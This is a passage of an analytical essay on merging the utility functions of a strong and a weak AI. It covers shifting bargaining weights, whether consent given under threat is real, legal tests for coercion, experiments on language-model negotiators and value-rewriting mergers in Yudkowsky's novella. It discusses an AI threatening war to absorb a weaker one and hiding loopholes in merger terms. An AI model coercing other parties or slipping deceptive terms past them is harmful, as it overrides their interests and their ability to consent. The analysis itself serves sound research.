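Suppose these are the only two possibilities and Weak has to choose in advance. If it values units linearly, it should prefer the treaty when the chance of growth is above about 9.9%, the point at which the treaty also gives it one unit on average. With square-root utility, the chance of growth must exceed about 29%. With logarithmic utility, it must exceed two-thirds, since falling from 1 unit to 0.01 then hurts twice as much as rising from 1 unit to 10 helps. If Weak fears being left with almost nothing, it therefore has good reason to give up the right to renegotiate, even if it thinks growth is more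 likely than decline.

The treaty poses another danger to Weak if it expects to grow. Suppose both parties know how strong Weak will become, and nobody will use the units until after they renegotiate. If Weak's strength will reach 10%, Strong can expect 90 units from the treaty, slightly more than the 89.1 it would expect from war today. If Weak's strength will reach 12%, Strong can expect only 88 units and does better to attack now, while it still has a 99% chance of winning. Weak can avoid this attack by promising never to ask for more than 10.9 units, if it can make the promise irrevocable.

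Ideally, Weak would have a guaranteed unit and the right to ask for more if it grew. With a 10% chance of growing to 10% strength, Weak would expect 1.9 units from this deal. Strong would expect 98.1, still far more than it would get from war, so the request is not absurd. But Weak would have to remain separate. After a full merger, there is no Weak that could grow, so the successor would have to guess how strong Weak would have become, and a low guess would always benefit Strong's old goals.

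The parties must also decide whether to fix an amount, a share, or a weight. Suppose the successor later has 1,000 units to spend instead of 100. If the agreement guarantees Weak one unit, Weak's share falls from 1% to 0.1%. If it guarantees 1% of the total, Weak gets 10 units. A weight of 0.01 also gives Weak 10 units if both utilities are logarithmic, but still gives it nothing if both are linear. So even an unchangeable weight might not keep Weak's share from changing.

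### Weights that shift after signing

The weight may also change without anyone renegotiating. This happens in Critch's result about parties with different beliefs, which Critch and Russell (2017) explain in *Servant of Many Masters* using the example of a cake.

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each scores 20 points for half the cake and 30 for all of it. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, while Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20 points. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 points. So both would rather bet on the colour than split the cake.

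Critch and Russell prove that a robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this bet. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot halves the cake whatever its colour. If her weight is above 2/3, she always gets all of it, and if it is below 1/3, Bob does. To settle the bet, the robot has to change the weights after it sees the cake. It multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party had given to what the robot observed. For Strong and Weak, the rule is:

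new w_S : new w_W = w_S · P_S : w_W · P_W

Here P_S and P_W are the probabilities that Strong and Weak gave to the observation. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the new ratio is 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.1, or 9 to 1. Alice's weight is now 90%, so she gets the whole cake.

The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, the rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis given new evidence, but the robot uses it to move influence from one person to another. Alice gains influence after guessing the colour correctly because she and Bob both wanted the bet, not because her wish for cake has become more important. Critch stresses that the parties must accept this pattern if they want a Pareto optimal machine, because otherwise they pass up a deal that both of them would prefer.

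Suppose Strong and Weak make the same kind of bet, but Strong starts with 99% of the weight and Weak with 1%. Weak is 90% sure of green, and Strong is 90% sure of red. Weak's weight rises to about 8.3% if green appears and falls to about 0.11% if red appears. Weak therefore expects its weight to average about 7.5% afterwards, while Strong expects Weak's weight to average about 0.93%. Both are happy to sign because each expects to gain, but at least one of them is wrong about the odds.

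The effect can be very large over many observations. Suppose the successor makes seven observations in a row to which Strong had given twice as much probability as Weak. Weak's weight falls from 1% to about 0.008%. If both utilities are logarithmic and the successor then divides the 100 units, Weak gets about 0.008 units instead of 1. If Weak had been the better forecaster by the same margin, its weight would have risen to about 56%, and it would have received about 56 units.

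For linear parties, the weights decide who gets everything. Weak gets nothing until its forecasts have beaten Strong's by a combined factor of more than 99. Seven observations that each favor Weak's forecasts two to one give a factor of 128, so Weak would get all 100 units after the seventh.

Strong can accept this risk because it believes its own forecasts. If Strong's beliefs are correct, the ratio of Weak's probabilities to Strong's cannot average more than 1, so the chance of that ratio reaching 99 is at most 1 in 99. Strong therefore expects to lose no more than about one unit. But if Weak thinks its forecasts have a 50% chance of winning by that margin, it expects 50 units. The earlier advice that a linear Weak should choose war over a weighted sum assumed that both parties had the same beliefs. A linear Weak that disagrees with Strong, and is confident enough in its own forecasts,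 may have good reason to sign.

If Weak is wrong, though, it can lose its influence entirely. The rule multiplies Weak's weight by the probability Weak gave to each observation. If Weak was certain that something could never happen and the successor then observes it, the weight becomes zero. No later success can restore it, because each update only multiplies the existing weight. A weak party with good values could therefore disappear from the merged utility function because of one mistaken certainty, without anyone breaking the agreement.

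Weak could avoid this by adopting Strong's beliefs before the merger, since the weights stay fixed when the parties agree about the world. Weak would keep its 1%, but lose the chance to gain from what it knows. If Weak has seen things Strong hasn't, it might do better to trade that information for a weight above 1%. Critch suggests that one player could give up some of its weight in exchange for information that improves its beliefs, but he leaves the design of such a trade to later work.

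He also notes that the theorem does not account for what each player could get without an agreement, so the players still have to bargain over the starting weights.

Critch and Russell think that making these hidden bets explicit could help negotiations succeed, provided the parties remain willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled. In the cake example, suppose Alice is strong enough to seize half of the cake whenever she loses. Bob then gets half if the cake is green and nothing if it is red, so he expects 0.9 × 20 = 18 points. That is less than the 20 he would get from cutting the cake in half, so he refuses to bet.

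Weak is in Bob's position whenever Strong can take back what it loses. Weak would still lose weight for bad forecasts but would gain little for good ones. Critch and Russell add that real parties usually continue to exist alongside the agent that serves them, and may keep some control over it. They say such cases still need detailed modelling.

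## Is agreement given from a weak position real consent?

Weak might sign a merger because refusing would be worse, just as someone might hand a wallet to an armed robber. Weak and the robber's victim both understand the choice and pick the option they prefer, yet hardly anyone would say that the victim consented. If Weak's agreement is like the victim's, it does little to justify the merger, even if Weak studied the terms carefully.

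### The threat of war in the terms

The argument that Weak has not really consented starts from the common moral belief that an agreement made under threat does not bind the threatened party. It then claims that if the weights match each party's chance of winning a war, the threat of war helps set the terms, even if Strong never mentions fighting. In the running example, a successor that divides the resource by the odds of victory gives Weak 1 unit. If Weak had a 10% chance of winning, it would get 10 units, even though its goals would be the same.

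The acceptance test doesn't refute this argument, because handing a wallet to a robber would pass the same test. Weak prefers one unit to the 0.9 it expects from war, just as a robbery victim prefers losing a wallet to being killed.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), attacked the idea that people consent to a government simply by staying in its territory. He doubted that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language, and lives from day to day on small wages, has a free choice to leave. He thought one might as well claim that a man consents to a ship captain's rule by staying aboard, even though he was carried onto the ship asleep and would drown if he left.

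Weak is in a better position than the passenger in one respect, because it reads the terms and signs. Suppose instead that the man is awake on a collapsing pier, and the captain will take him aboard only if he promises lifelong obedience. He chooses to board, but his only alternative is still to end up in the sea. Whether his promise binds him seems to depend partly on why the pier is collapsing. The promise seems not to be binding if the captain sawed through the supports, but the answer is less clear if a storm damaged them.

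Hume also held that people can consent by their conduct only if they believe the matter depends on their choice. His clearest example is a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. Weak meets this condition if its refusal would stop the merger. If Strong would absorb Weak by conquest anyway, Weak's signature affects only the terms.

Hume called consent the best foundation a government can have, but thought that fraud or violence had tainted it in almost every real case. He concluded that governments' authority must also have some other basis. A defender of mergers could similarly argue that avoiding a war is good for both parties, whether or not Weak's consent is real. But that argument supports every peaceful division equally well, so it gives no reason to prefer the one that leaves Weak with 1 unit.

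### Threats, offers and baselines

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known account of how threats differ from offers in his essay *Coercion* (1969). A proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of someone's action worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if it makes them better. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer therefore depends on the baseline, which is what would have happened without the proposal.

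Nozick saw that "expected" can mean either what people predict or what morality requires. He imagined an owner who beats his slave every morning, then promises to skip the next beating if the slave does a task. This is an offer compared with the usual beating, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. When the two baselines differ, Nozick suggested using the one the recipient prefers, so the slave faces a threat.

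Suppose Weak lives on 5 of the 100 units and Strong on the other 95. Strong proposes a merger that will devote 1 unit to Weak's purposes, and will go to war if Weak refuses. Weak expects 0.9 units from war, so compared with war, the merger is an offer worth 0.1 units. Compared with being left in peace, it leaves Weak 4 units worse off. Provided that Strong has a duty not to attack, the proposal is a threat by Nozick's rule, because Weak prefers the peaceful baseline.

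The rule gives less guidance if nobody owns the 100 units yet, as when two AIs reach an empty galaxy together, because it depends on what each is entitled to. Leaving the weaker AI with 1 unit would seem like theft if they are entitled to equal shares, but generous if each is entitled only to what it can hold.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls denied that giving each person a share according to their "threat advantage" is a conception of justice. He discussed an example by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite in which Matthew, a trumpeter, and Luke, a pianist, can hear each other play and must divide the evenings between them. Braithwaite's solution gives Matthew 27 evenings for every 16 of Luke's. Matthew gets more because he would rather they both played at once than have silence, whereas Luke prefers silence, so failing to agree would hurt Luke more.

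Strong could use this objection too, because Weak owes most of its share under the Nash solution to the damage a war would do. Someone who rejects threat advantage has to reject this source of Weak's bargaining power along with Strong's. Rawls proposed instead that the parties choose principles without knowing their own positions, which would help Weak only if Strong agreed to reason that way.

Sen made a related point about the Nash solution in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). Unemployed workers may accept extremely low wages and bad conditions because they could starve without a job. A bargaining theory may correctly predict this contract, but Sen denied that this makes the contract desirable. Fear of loss lowers Weak's Nash share in the same way.

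### Can any agreement escape power?

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that power can't be kept out of a bargain. He imagines two groups racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI with broadly human abilities. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if most habitats disappear. Each group has a 50% chance of winning everything and values that outcome at 100, so the race is worth 50 to each. If they agreed to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, each might get an outcome worth 60.

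Neither group has to hold the other's values to want such a deal. Tomasik thinks each side's share should reflect its chance of winning. He admits that this conflicts with the democratic intuition that everyone deserves an equal say, but calls compromises "necessarily weighted by power".

He also describes Farmer Joe, who supports slavery and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. Joe's side has so little power that a compromise would be more than 99% against slavery. The example is a useful check on sympathy for weak parties, since few people would want Joe's values to get more weight just because he has no good alternative.

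Tomasik may well be right that agreements between unequal parties will reflect their relative power. But a ransom also reflects the relative power of kidnapper and family, and nobody infers that the family consented to it freely. His claim also leaves much of the bargain undetermined, because many divisions would be better than war for both Strong and Weak.

Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, a working paper by a single author, separates the question of who controls a decision from the question of who authorised it. People may put up little resistance because they agree, or because they cannot leave or would pay dearly for objecting, so Farzulla does not count low resistance as consent. His axiom is that nobody should be bound by a commitment they did not authorise, with each party's standing weighted by its stake. For Strong and Weak, the condition is:

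s_S · c_S + s_W · c_W ≥ θ · (s_S + s_W)

Here *s* is a party's stake in the decision, *c* is 1 if it consents and 0 if it doesn't, and θ is the threshold for authorisation. The axiom sets θ at 1, which gives Weak a veto however small its stake. Farzulla treats lower thresholds as relaxations of the axiom. With a two-thirds threshold and stakes of 99 and 1, for example, Strong could authorise the merger alone. Under any lower threshold, it matters a great deal how stakes are measured, because Weak might control 1% of the resources but have its whole existence at stake.

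Even the veto doesn't show that a party agreed willingly. The axiom records consent as yes or no, and Farzulla acknowledges that this doesn't distinguish enthusiastic support from reluctant acceptance, or from agreement when every option was unacceptable. A Weak that signs to avoid war gets a 1, the same as one that signs gladly. The paper also proposes a formula for predicting friction between parties, but in Farzulla's own tests on simulated learning agents, it did worse than a simpler model that treated its ingredients separately.

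There is also a practical reason to treat some agreements made under threat as binding. Thomas Hobbes held that, where no government exists, a promise to pay a ransom is binding even if it was made out of fear. If Weak's promises never bound it in such conditions, Strong would gain nothing by accepting them and would fight. Weak would then expect 0.9 units instead of at least 1. But if threats reliably produce binding promises, strong parties have more reason to threaten. Weak might therefore want its own promise to bind once a war is near, but also want a general rule that makes such promises worthless.

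### Wertheimer's puzzle

Now suppose nobody threatens war. Strong holds 99 units, Weak holds 1, and a merger would save enough duplicated work to give the successor 110. Strong offers terms that devote 108.9 units to its own purposes and 1.1 to Weak's. Weak would gain a tenth of a unit, so it agrees.

Strong could have refused to merge without wronging anyone. In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer asked how a deal like this could be morally worse than no deal when both parties agree to it and both gain. The view that it cannot be worse is called the nonworseness claim.

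The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes a hiker, lost in the desert, who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The purchase leaves the hiker better off than no sale would, but worse off than a fair sale would. Similarly, Weak gains 0.1 units compared with staying separate, but ends up with 4.9 less than the 6 units it would have under an even split of the 10-unit gain.

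This explains what Weak can complain about, but not why Strong may stay separate and give Weak nothing, yet may not merge and give it only a little. One possible answer is that some duties begin only once someone acts. A passer-by may be free to stay out of a burning building, but if they go in and carry out one child, they should not leave another who could have come at no extra risk. Similarly, Strong may be free to stay separate, but if it merges, it should divide the gain fairly.

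Wertheimer's own standard for a fair division is the price that a competitive market would produce without undue pressure or hidden information. John Locke had a similar idea in the seventeenth century, when he called it unjust to charge a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100. Equal gain for both parties, each measured in their own terms, would not work as a standard. If the hiker values survival at $1 million, the $1,000 sale gives the hiker 99.9% of the total gain, so by that standard the hiker would seem to be exploiting the seller.

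When there is only one Strong, no market sets the terms of a merger, and Weak has no competing offer to point to. If two equally strong parties bid against each other to absorb Weak, each might offer Weak most of the gain from absorbing it.

Other philosophers accept the nonworseness claim and argue that if the weaker party's consent is valid, many familiar cases of exploitation are not wrong. This argument has some force when the stronger party did not cause the weakness. People who need a job or an operation still make real decisions, and it can be insulting to treat their agreement as meaningless.

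In *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, Faraci (2019) defends a position between these two. Employment can be wrongfully exploitative even if both sides consent and benefit, but outsiders may have good reason not to prevent it. Someone who thinks Strong's terms are shameful could therefore let the merger go ahead, because blocking it would deprive Weak of its 0.1 units.

Outsiders might do better to require a minimum share for Weak than to block the merger or leave it alone. If Weak had to get at least 5 units, Strong would still get 105, more than the 99 it has now, so it would have reason to merge. If the minimum were 12, Strong would get only 98 and would stay separate. The worry that protection will leave the weak with nothing is therefore sound only when the protection takes more from the strong than they would otherwise gain from the merger.

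Wertheimer's puzzle doesn't help Strong if Strong plans to attack. The puzzle depends on Strong being entitled to walk away and leave Weak in peace. In the running example, Strong's alternative to the merger is a war it may have no right to start.

### Two legal tests

Lawyers have had to make workable rules for when agreement given from a weak position counts as consent. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties deals with coercion in two articles.

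- **Article 51** covers coercion of a state's representative. If someone procured the state's consent through acts or threats directed against that person, the consent has no legal effect.
- **Article 52** covers coercion of the state itself. A treaty is void if the threat or use of force procured its conclusion, in violation of the principles of international law embodied in the Charter of the United Nations.

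Neither article mentions the fairness of the terms, so a harsh treaty between very unequal states can be valid, and even a generous one is void if one side obtained it by an unlawful threat. Because the rule covers only unlawful force, a state that defeats an aggressor can still make a binding peace. During the negotiations, a group of mostly developing states wanted "force" to include economic and political pressure. The conference left the article's wording unchanged and condemned such pressure in a separate declaration.

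The convention also denies a coercer two easy ways to save a coerced treaty. Under Article 44, nobody can keep the acceptable clauses by cutting out the rest. Under Article 45, a state that goes along with a treaty can lose some objections to it, but not an objection under Articles 51 or 52.

Contract law pays more attention to the terms. In *Uber v. Heller* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the standard contract of David Heller, who delivered food in Toronto through Uber's app. The contract sent disputes to mediation and arbitration in the Netherlands, which would have cost him US$14,500 in initial fees, most of what he earned in a year. The majority held this clause invalid because it was unconscionable. That finding requires both of the following:

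1. **Inequality of bargaining power.** One party cannot adequately protect its interests in the contracting process.
2. **A resulting improvident bargain.** When the parties made the contract, its terms unduly advantaged the stronger party or unduly disadvantaged the more vulnerable one.

The stronger party need not have intended to take advantage, or even have known about the weakness. The majority's examples of inequality included a rescue at sea, where one side desperately needs the other, and contracts that only one side can fully understand. Because almost any deal improves the position of someone in desperate circumstances, the majority said judges in such cases should ask whether the stronger party was unduly enriched, for instance by charging far more than the usual price. This is close to the encyclopedia's answer to Wertheimer, that a deal isn't fair just because it leaves the weaker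 party better off than disaster would.

One judge agreed that Heller should win but thought this test was too vague and too broad. Businesses might not know which of their contracts courts would enforce.

### Four mergers

Suppose again that Strong holds 99 units, Weak holds 1, and their successor will have 110, of which 1.1 will go to Weak's purposes. Weak might sign this agreement in any of four situations. Neither legal test was meant for merging AIs, so the results apply only by analogy.

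| Weak's situation | Articles 51 and 52 | *Uber v. Heller* |
|---|---|---|
| It is simply small | Valid | Probably enforceable |
| Strong threatens to attack | Void, whatever the terms | Unconscionable if the terms are one-sided |
| Strong weakened it earlier | Depends on whether Strong used armed force | Probably unconscionable |
| A third power will destroy it if it refuses | Probably valid | Unconscionable if Strong profits unduly |

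If Weak is only small, it can refuse the contract and keep its unit. If it understands the terms and is free to bargain, it can protect its interests, so the lopsided division alone doesn't make the contract unconscionable.

That verdict may be too comfortable. *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor, 2022) surveys models in which two groups repeatedly divide a resource of 10 by demanding 3, 5 or 7. If two demands add up to more than 10, both sides get nothing. The groups differ only in an arbitrary label, and their members copy whatever has worked for others in their group. They can settle into a stable custom in which one group always demands 7 and the other always demands 3. A member of the poorer group who demands 5 gets nothing, so members have no reason to ask for more. The poorer group agrees to 3 every time, even though nobody threatens it. If mergers settled into such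 a custom, a small Weak might accept 1.1 units only because every Strong had learned to offer no more.

When Strong threatens to attack, the two tests can give different results. If Strong frightens Weak into accepting 20 units, Article 52 makes the agreement void. A judge who applied only the unconscionability test might not find the agreement improvident, though judges can also set contracts aside for duress, a separate ground that covers illegitimate pressure. The treaty test fits the idea that Weak should make its own choice, while the contract test fits the idea that Weak should not be left worse off by the deal.

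Suppose Weak once held 10 units, Strong took 9, and Strong now makes a polite offer. If Strong took the units by armed attack, Weak could argue under Article 52 that force procured the agreement. If Strong instead cut off Weak's trade until Weak sold them cheaply, most lawyers would say that Article 52 does not apply. Under the *Heller* test, the outcome depends on whether Weak can now protect itself and how one-sided the terms are, not on how the inequality arose.

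Splitting the gain equally would still preserve the earlier wrong. Weak would get 6 units, whereas an equal split before the seizure would have given it 15. This happens because bargaining solutions take the parties' current positions as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection, using the example of a traveller who has to sell her phone cheaply because a burglar emptied her hotel room. The philosopher Hillel Steiner defines exploitation in terms of prior injustice, so Strong exploits Weak if an earlier injustice leaves Strong gaining more from the deal, and Weak gaining less, than they otherwise would have.

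In the fourth situation, a third power will destroy Weak, and Strong will protect it only if they merge. Article 52 probably doesn't help, because Strong made no threat. The situation is like the collapsing pier after a storm. Weak gains a great deal by signing, so the useful question under *Heller* is how much Strong must give up to protect it. If protecting Weak takes a lot of Strong's resources, leaving Weak 1.1 units might be reasonable. If Strong could easily protect Weak without absorbing it, demanding a merger resembles a rescuer insisting on keeping the ship. If Strong is itself the power that will destroy Weak, this is just a more extreme threat.

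Both tests also assume that someone can challenge the agreement afterwards. Heller was still a separate person and could go to court. After a full merger, Weak would have no representative to argue that Strong had coerced it, so any check on its consent would have to come before the merger. The successor could later approve the merger on Weak's behalf, but the merger itself may have produced that approval.

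### Competence to consent

A party can agree to something it does not understand even when no one threatens it. Suppose Weak has linear utility and accepts a 1% weight because it expects a 1% share, but Strong knows that maximizing the weighted sum will give Weak nothing. Weak has not agreed to that outcome, even though no clause in the contract is false.

To be competent to consent to a merger, Weak would therefore need not only to read the contract but also to predict how the successor will use the weights and what it will do in situations nobody has yet seen, and to detect any loophole Strong has built in. A much less capable party might be unable to do any of this. Independent advice could help, and the majority in *Heller* treated it as relevant where it reduces the inequality between the parties. But an adviser capable of checking Strong's work might be another strong party with its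 own interests.

Experiments with language models give some evidence on the simplest part of this question, whether a negotiator can tell that a contract will lose it money. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Both knew that each item cost 30 to make and sold for 60, but only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. Both had instructions to reject any contract with a negative expected profit.

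In the main experiment, each model negotiated with a copy of itself. The cheaper or older models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6%, and the most capable group in 0.0%. The rates also varied widely among the weaker models:

| Weaker model | Negotiations ending in a loss-making contract |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.0% |
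| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2.9% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash is the only one of the three models that can reason at length before it answers. Buyers made most of the mistakes, by paying more than they could expect to earn from the goods. Working out those expected earnings is harder than the seller's task, which is only to check that the payment covers the cost.

These figures measure how often a weak negotiator agrees to something it was instructed to refuse. They do not measure how often a strong negotiator tricks a weak one, because both sides were copies of the same model. If a person had sent GPT-4o-mini to negotiate, it would be odd to treat its acceptance of a loss as that person's considered consent. The near-zero rates for better models suggest that this particular problem disappears as models become more capable, at least when the rules are explicit and the arithmetic is short.

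Unequal ability still affects the terms when neither side makes an outright mistake. Liang and Xu also paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini in 480 negotiations, all of which ended in agreement. As a buyer, GPT-5-mini got 35.2% of the joint profit against GPT-5.2, compared with 41.9% against a copy of itself. As a seller, it got 47.7%, compared with 58.1%. But ability did not predict the results between models from different companies. Alibaba's most capable model, Qwen3-Max, got only 27.3% of the joint profit as a seller against its rivals' best models.

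Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found a similar gap when nine models haggled over cars, electronics and houses. They used 50 real products and gave the buyer five budgets for each. Stronger models generally got better prices as both buyers and sellers, but the choice of seller mattered more than the choice of buyer. The discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points across buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but by up to 14.9 points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

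Some buyers in the experiment exceeded their budgets, and some sellers sold below the wholesale cost. Buyers with large budgets also tended to settle for smaller discounts, although their instructions were to get the lowest price. Zhu and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier and had GPT-4o estimate the wholesale costs, so the exact profits are less reliable than the ranking.

### Do language models respond to leverage?

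The argument about threats assumes that bargaining power affects the terms. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found little sign of this in four small OpenAI models. The models negotiated the price of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Each model played both roles in 100 negotiations. Human pairs typically settled at $230,000, the midpoint, while GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole gain.

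The experimenters then changed the parties' circumstances in six ways, such as by making the seller desperate for cash or giving the buyer several other houses to choose from. When the models also had details of the house and its neighbours, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six cases. GPT-o4-mini's was $226,300 with a strong seller and $235,000 with a weak one, although a strong seller would be expected to get the higher price.

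The prompts may explain part of this. A desperate seller had the same minimum price as a confident one, so the weakness was only in the description. Shah and colleagues also had human results only for the neutral setting, so the experiment cannot show that people would have responded better to the same descriptions.

Liang and Xu gave their models leverage as numbers, telling both sides how much each would lose from delay, and it had a large effect. In one setting, every extra round cut the value of a deal by 60% for the buyer and 10% for the seller, which should put the buyer in a very weak position. Bargaining theory predicts that this buyer will get about 13% of the joint profit, but the buyer got 40.2%. When the losses were reversed, the buyer got 70.9%, while theory predicts about 91%. Leverage moved the buyer's share by about 31 percentage points, compared with a predicted 78.

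So these models did respond to power when they could calculate with it, but they stayed closer to an even split than self-interest would suggest. A weak party might welcome that habit in the other side's negotiator but would be unwise to rely on it in a merger. The habit may come from how companies trained these models, and a Strong that noticed how much it was giving away could instruct or train its negotiator to stop.

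Liang and Xu recommend that firms using weaker models automatically check every contract for expected losses. This would have caught the bad deals in their experiment, where a short formula gives the profit from a contract. A merger has no comparable formula unless the parties can already predict what the successor will do.

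## Does approval count if the merger itself changed the party's values?

A defender of mergers might appeal to what Weak thinks afterwards instead of what it agreed to beforehand. If both parties approve of the completed merger, it is hard to see who could object. How much their approval counts depends on how they merged.

Dai's main proposal, which we can call successor-building, leaves the original parties' values unchanged. If someone kept the old Weak running, it could judge the successor's work by the values it always had. In his variant for minds that cannot fuse, which we can call self-rewriting, both parties approve of the result because they now want whatever the common function recommends.

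Suppose Weak rewrites itself to maximize a merged function that puts a weight of 0.99 on Strong's utility and 0.01 on Weak's old utility, and both utilities are linear. Giving all 100 units to Strong's goals scores 99 on the merged function, the highest possible score. The Nash division, which gives 5.9 units to Weak's old goals, scores only 93.2. The rewritten Weak therefore prefers giving its old goals nothing to a deal it would once have been delighted to get. Because it would be just as content if the weight on its old goals had been zero, its approval shows that the rewriting worked but not that the terms were good.

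A party can also act on a shared utility function without adopting it as its own. Oesterheld considers civilisations so far apart that they may never meet, and argues that they should all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions, because each one that takes the others' values into account makes it more likely that the others do the same. A civilisation can follow this advice for the sake of its old values. It would still see the sum as a compromise. If it learned that the others were not doing their part, it would have reason to stop, while a party whose values had been rewritten would not.

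### Babyeaters, humans and Superhappies

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) to illustrate some points about rational conduct and metaethics (the study of what moral claims are). In its central negotiation, which involves no AI, three very unequal species discuss merging by rewriting themselves.

A human research ship meets two alien ships at the site of an exploding star. One belongs to the Babyeaters, who have weaker technology than the humans. They have hundreds of children and eat nearly all of them, at an age when the children can talk and beg for their lives. Their ancestors began doing this because they could not feed so many, and their morality developed around the practice, so that their word for "good" means eating children. They are also honourable and have lived in peace for centuries.

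The human crew is horrified. One officer suggests altering the Babyeaters' genes so that they have only one child at a time. The ship's psychologist answers that they would grow up loathing themselves for being unable to eat babies. Changing their values as well would leave them content, so if contentment settled the matter, this deeper intervention would be more acceptable than changing their bodies alone.

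The Superhappies, who arrive last, are far more advanced than either of the others. They have removed bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles from their own lives, and they feel other creatures' suffering as their own. They see humans roughly as humans see the Babyeaters, as a species that lets its children suffer when it could stop. Their negotiator proposes to combine the three species' utility functions, with compensation for every change they demand:

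| | Would give up | Would take on |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eating conscious children; pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Eating offspring that flee and protest but are not yet conscious |
| Humans | Pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Having extra infants and eating most of them shortly before they become conscious; a kind of love known only to the Superhappies |
| Superhappies | Some of the simplicity of their pleasures, but not much of the total | Having and eating extra infants; a sense of humour; making art that humans enjoy |

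The Babyeaters refuse, so the Superhappies destroy their ship and prepare to impose the changes by force. Akon, the human commander, says he is inclined to accept. Yudkowsky then gives two endings.

In the "Normal Ending", the change goes ahead. A quarter of the crew kill themselves first, and on Earth many parents kill their children too. Akon expects that the survivors, once changed, will regret these deaths far more bitterly and will also regret that nobody ate the infants' bodies. He then boards a Superhappy ship and lives happily ever after.

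In the "True Ending", the ship's Confessor, an officer who guards the crew's sanity and has sworn never to take command, knocks Akon unconscious and does so anyway. The crew blow up the star the Superhappies would have used to reach Earth. This kills fifteen billion people and saves the rest of humanity from the change, while leaving the Superhappies free to rescue the Babyeaters' children.

The endings' titles are weak evidence of a verdict, because Yudkowsky published the story in instalments and told readers that the second ending would become the true one only if somebody suggested it in time. The regrets that Akon foresees are better evidence about approval. By his present values, he is right to grieve for the dead children, but it would be monstrous to regret that nobody ate them. After the change he will feel both regrets equally sincerely, so he cannot use sincerity to decide which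 to trust.

### Does it help that the strongest species changes too?

Akon is impressed that the Superhappies offer to change themselves. He admits that the humans had not thought of compensating the Babyeaters, and he believes the Superhappies would have proposed the same terms whichever species was most powerful. In the Normal Ending, the Superhappies keep their word, and their ships arrive already redesigned to look beautiful to all three species.

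Two parties can both rewrite themselves but change by very different amounts. At weights of 99 to 1, a linear Strong still spends all 100 units as before, so its change has no practical effect. To compare the parties fairly, we have to look at what the strong party will now do that it would once have refused. The Superhappies do well by this standard, since they would now raise infants for eating, which they had no wish to do before.

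The Superhappies still protect what matters most to them, since they will accept more complex pleasures only if their total pleasure does not fall significantly. Humans get no similar guarantee that they will keep whatever they think pain contributes to their lives. The Babyeaters fare worse, because their sacrifice means overcoming their love for a child, and they would now eat something that was never conscious. A more even exchange might have required the Superhappies to accept a little pain.

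The treatment of the Babyeaters also shows that a party can be compensated without having consented. Humans and Superhappies will take up infant-eating to compensate a species that rejected the bargain. Similarly, when a government takes someone's land for a railway, paying for it makes the taking less unjust, but the owner still hasn't agreed to sell.

Still, the changes the Superhappies would make to themselves may give humans a good reason to accept. A large and fast-growing civilisation would take up humour and art that humans enjoy. A human who cared mainly about how much humour and art exists in the universe could welcome that before her own values were changed. It would matter less to someone who cared about humans remaining as they are.

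### Readers who would accept

Many readers thought humanity should take the offer. *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, an essay on the fiction wiki All The Tropes, presents the argument by contrasting the Superhappies' life with wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's pleasure circuits directly. People usually reject wireheading because it would cut them off from friends, creative work and discovery. But the Superhappies have all of these, and they came to the exploding star out of the same curiosity as the humans. The essay describes the choice as one between "Socrates dissatisfied and Archimedes satisfied", adapting the philosopher John Stuart Mill's view that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied.

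This argument appeals to things humans already value, so it doesn't depend on how pleased they would be afterwards. It works much better for removing pain than for eating infants. The essay mentions eating infants as the more obvious objection, then leaves it aside.

Another argument starts from what children want. The Superhappies' negotiator points out that hurt children do not reflect on the meaning of pain, but only call for it to stop. One reader who commented on *The Super Happy People*, the chapter in which she says this, asked whether she was simply right. He thought that if children do need some pain to learn, the Superhappies should be open to persuasion, because they value learning too. Another reader argued that infants should be free to leave their parents for the aliens, as they would prefer. The same reader faced the objection that human children take too long to develop minds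 capable of consenting. Small children would also refuse most injections, so their wishes can hardly settle the matter.

Some commenters gave reasons for refusing that the Superhappies ought to respect. The Superhappies had kept their own painful sympathy with others because they preferred not to complicate their minds unless they had to. Humans could be equally reluctant to remove pain, for fear of damaging other things they value. One commenter took the negotiator's surprise at this reluctance as a sign that her species did not understand humans well enough to edit them. The Superhappies had already made one large mistake by assuming in their first message that humans enjoy childbirth.

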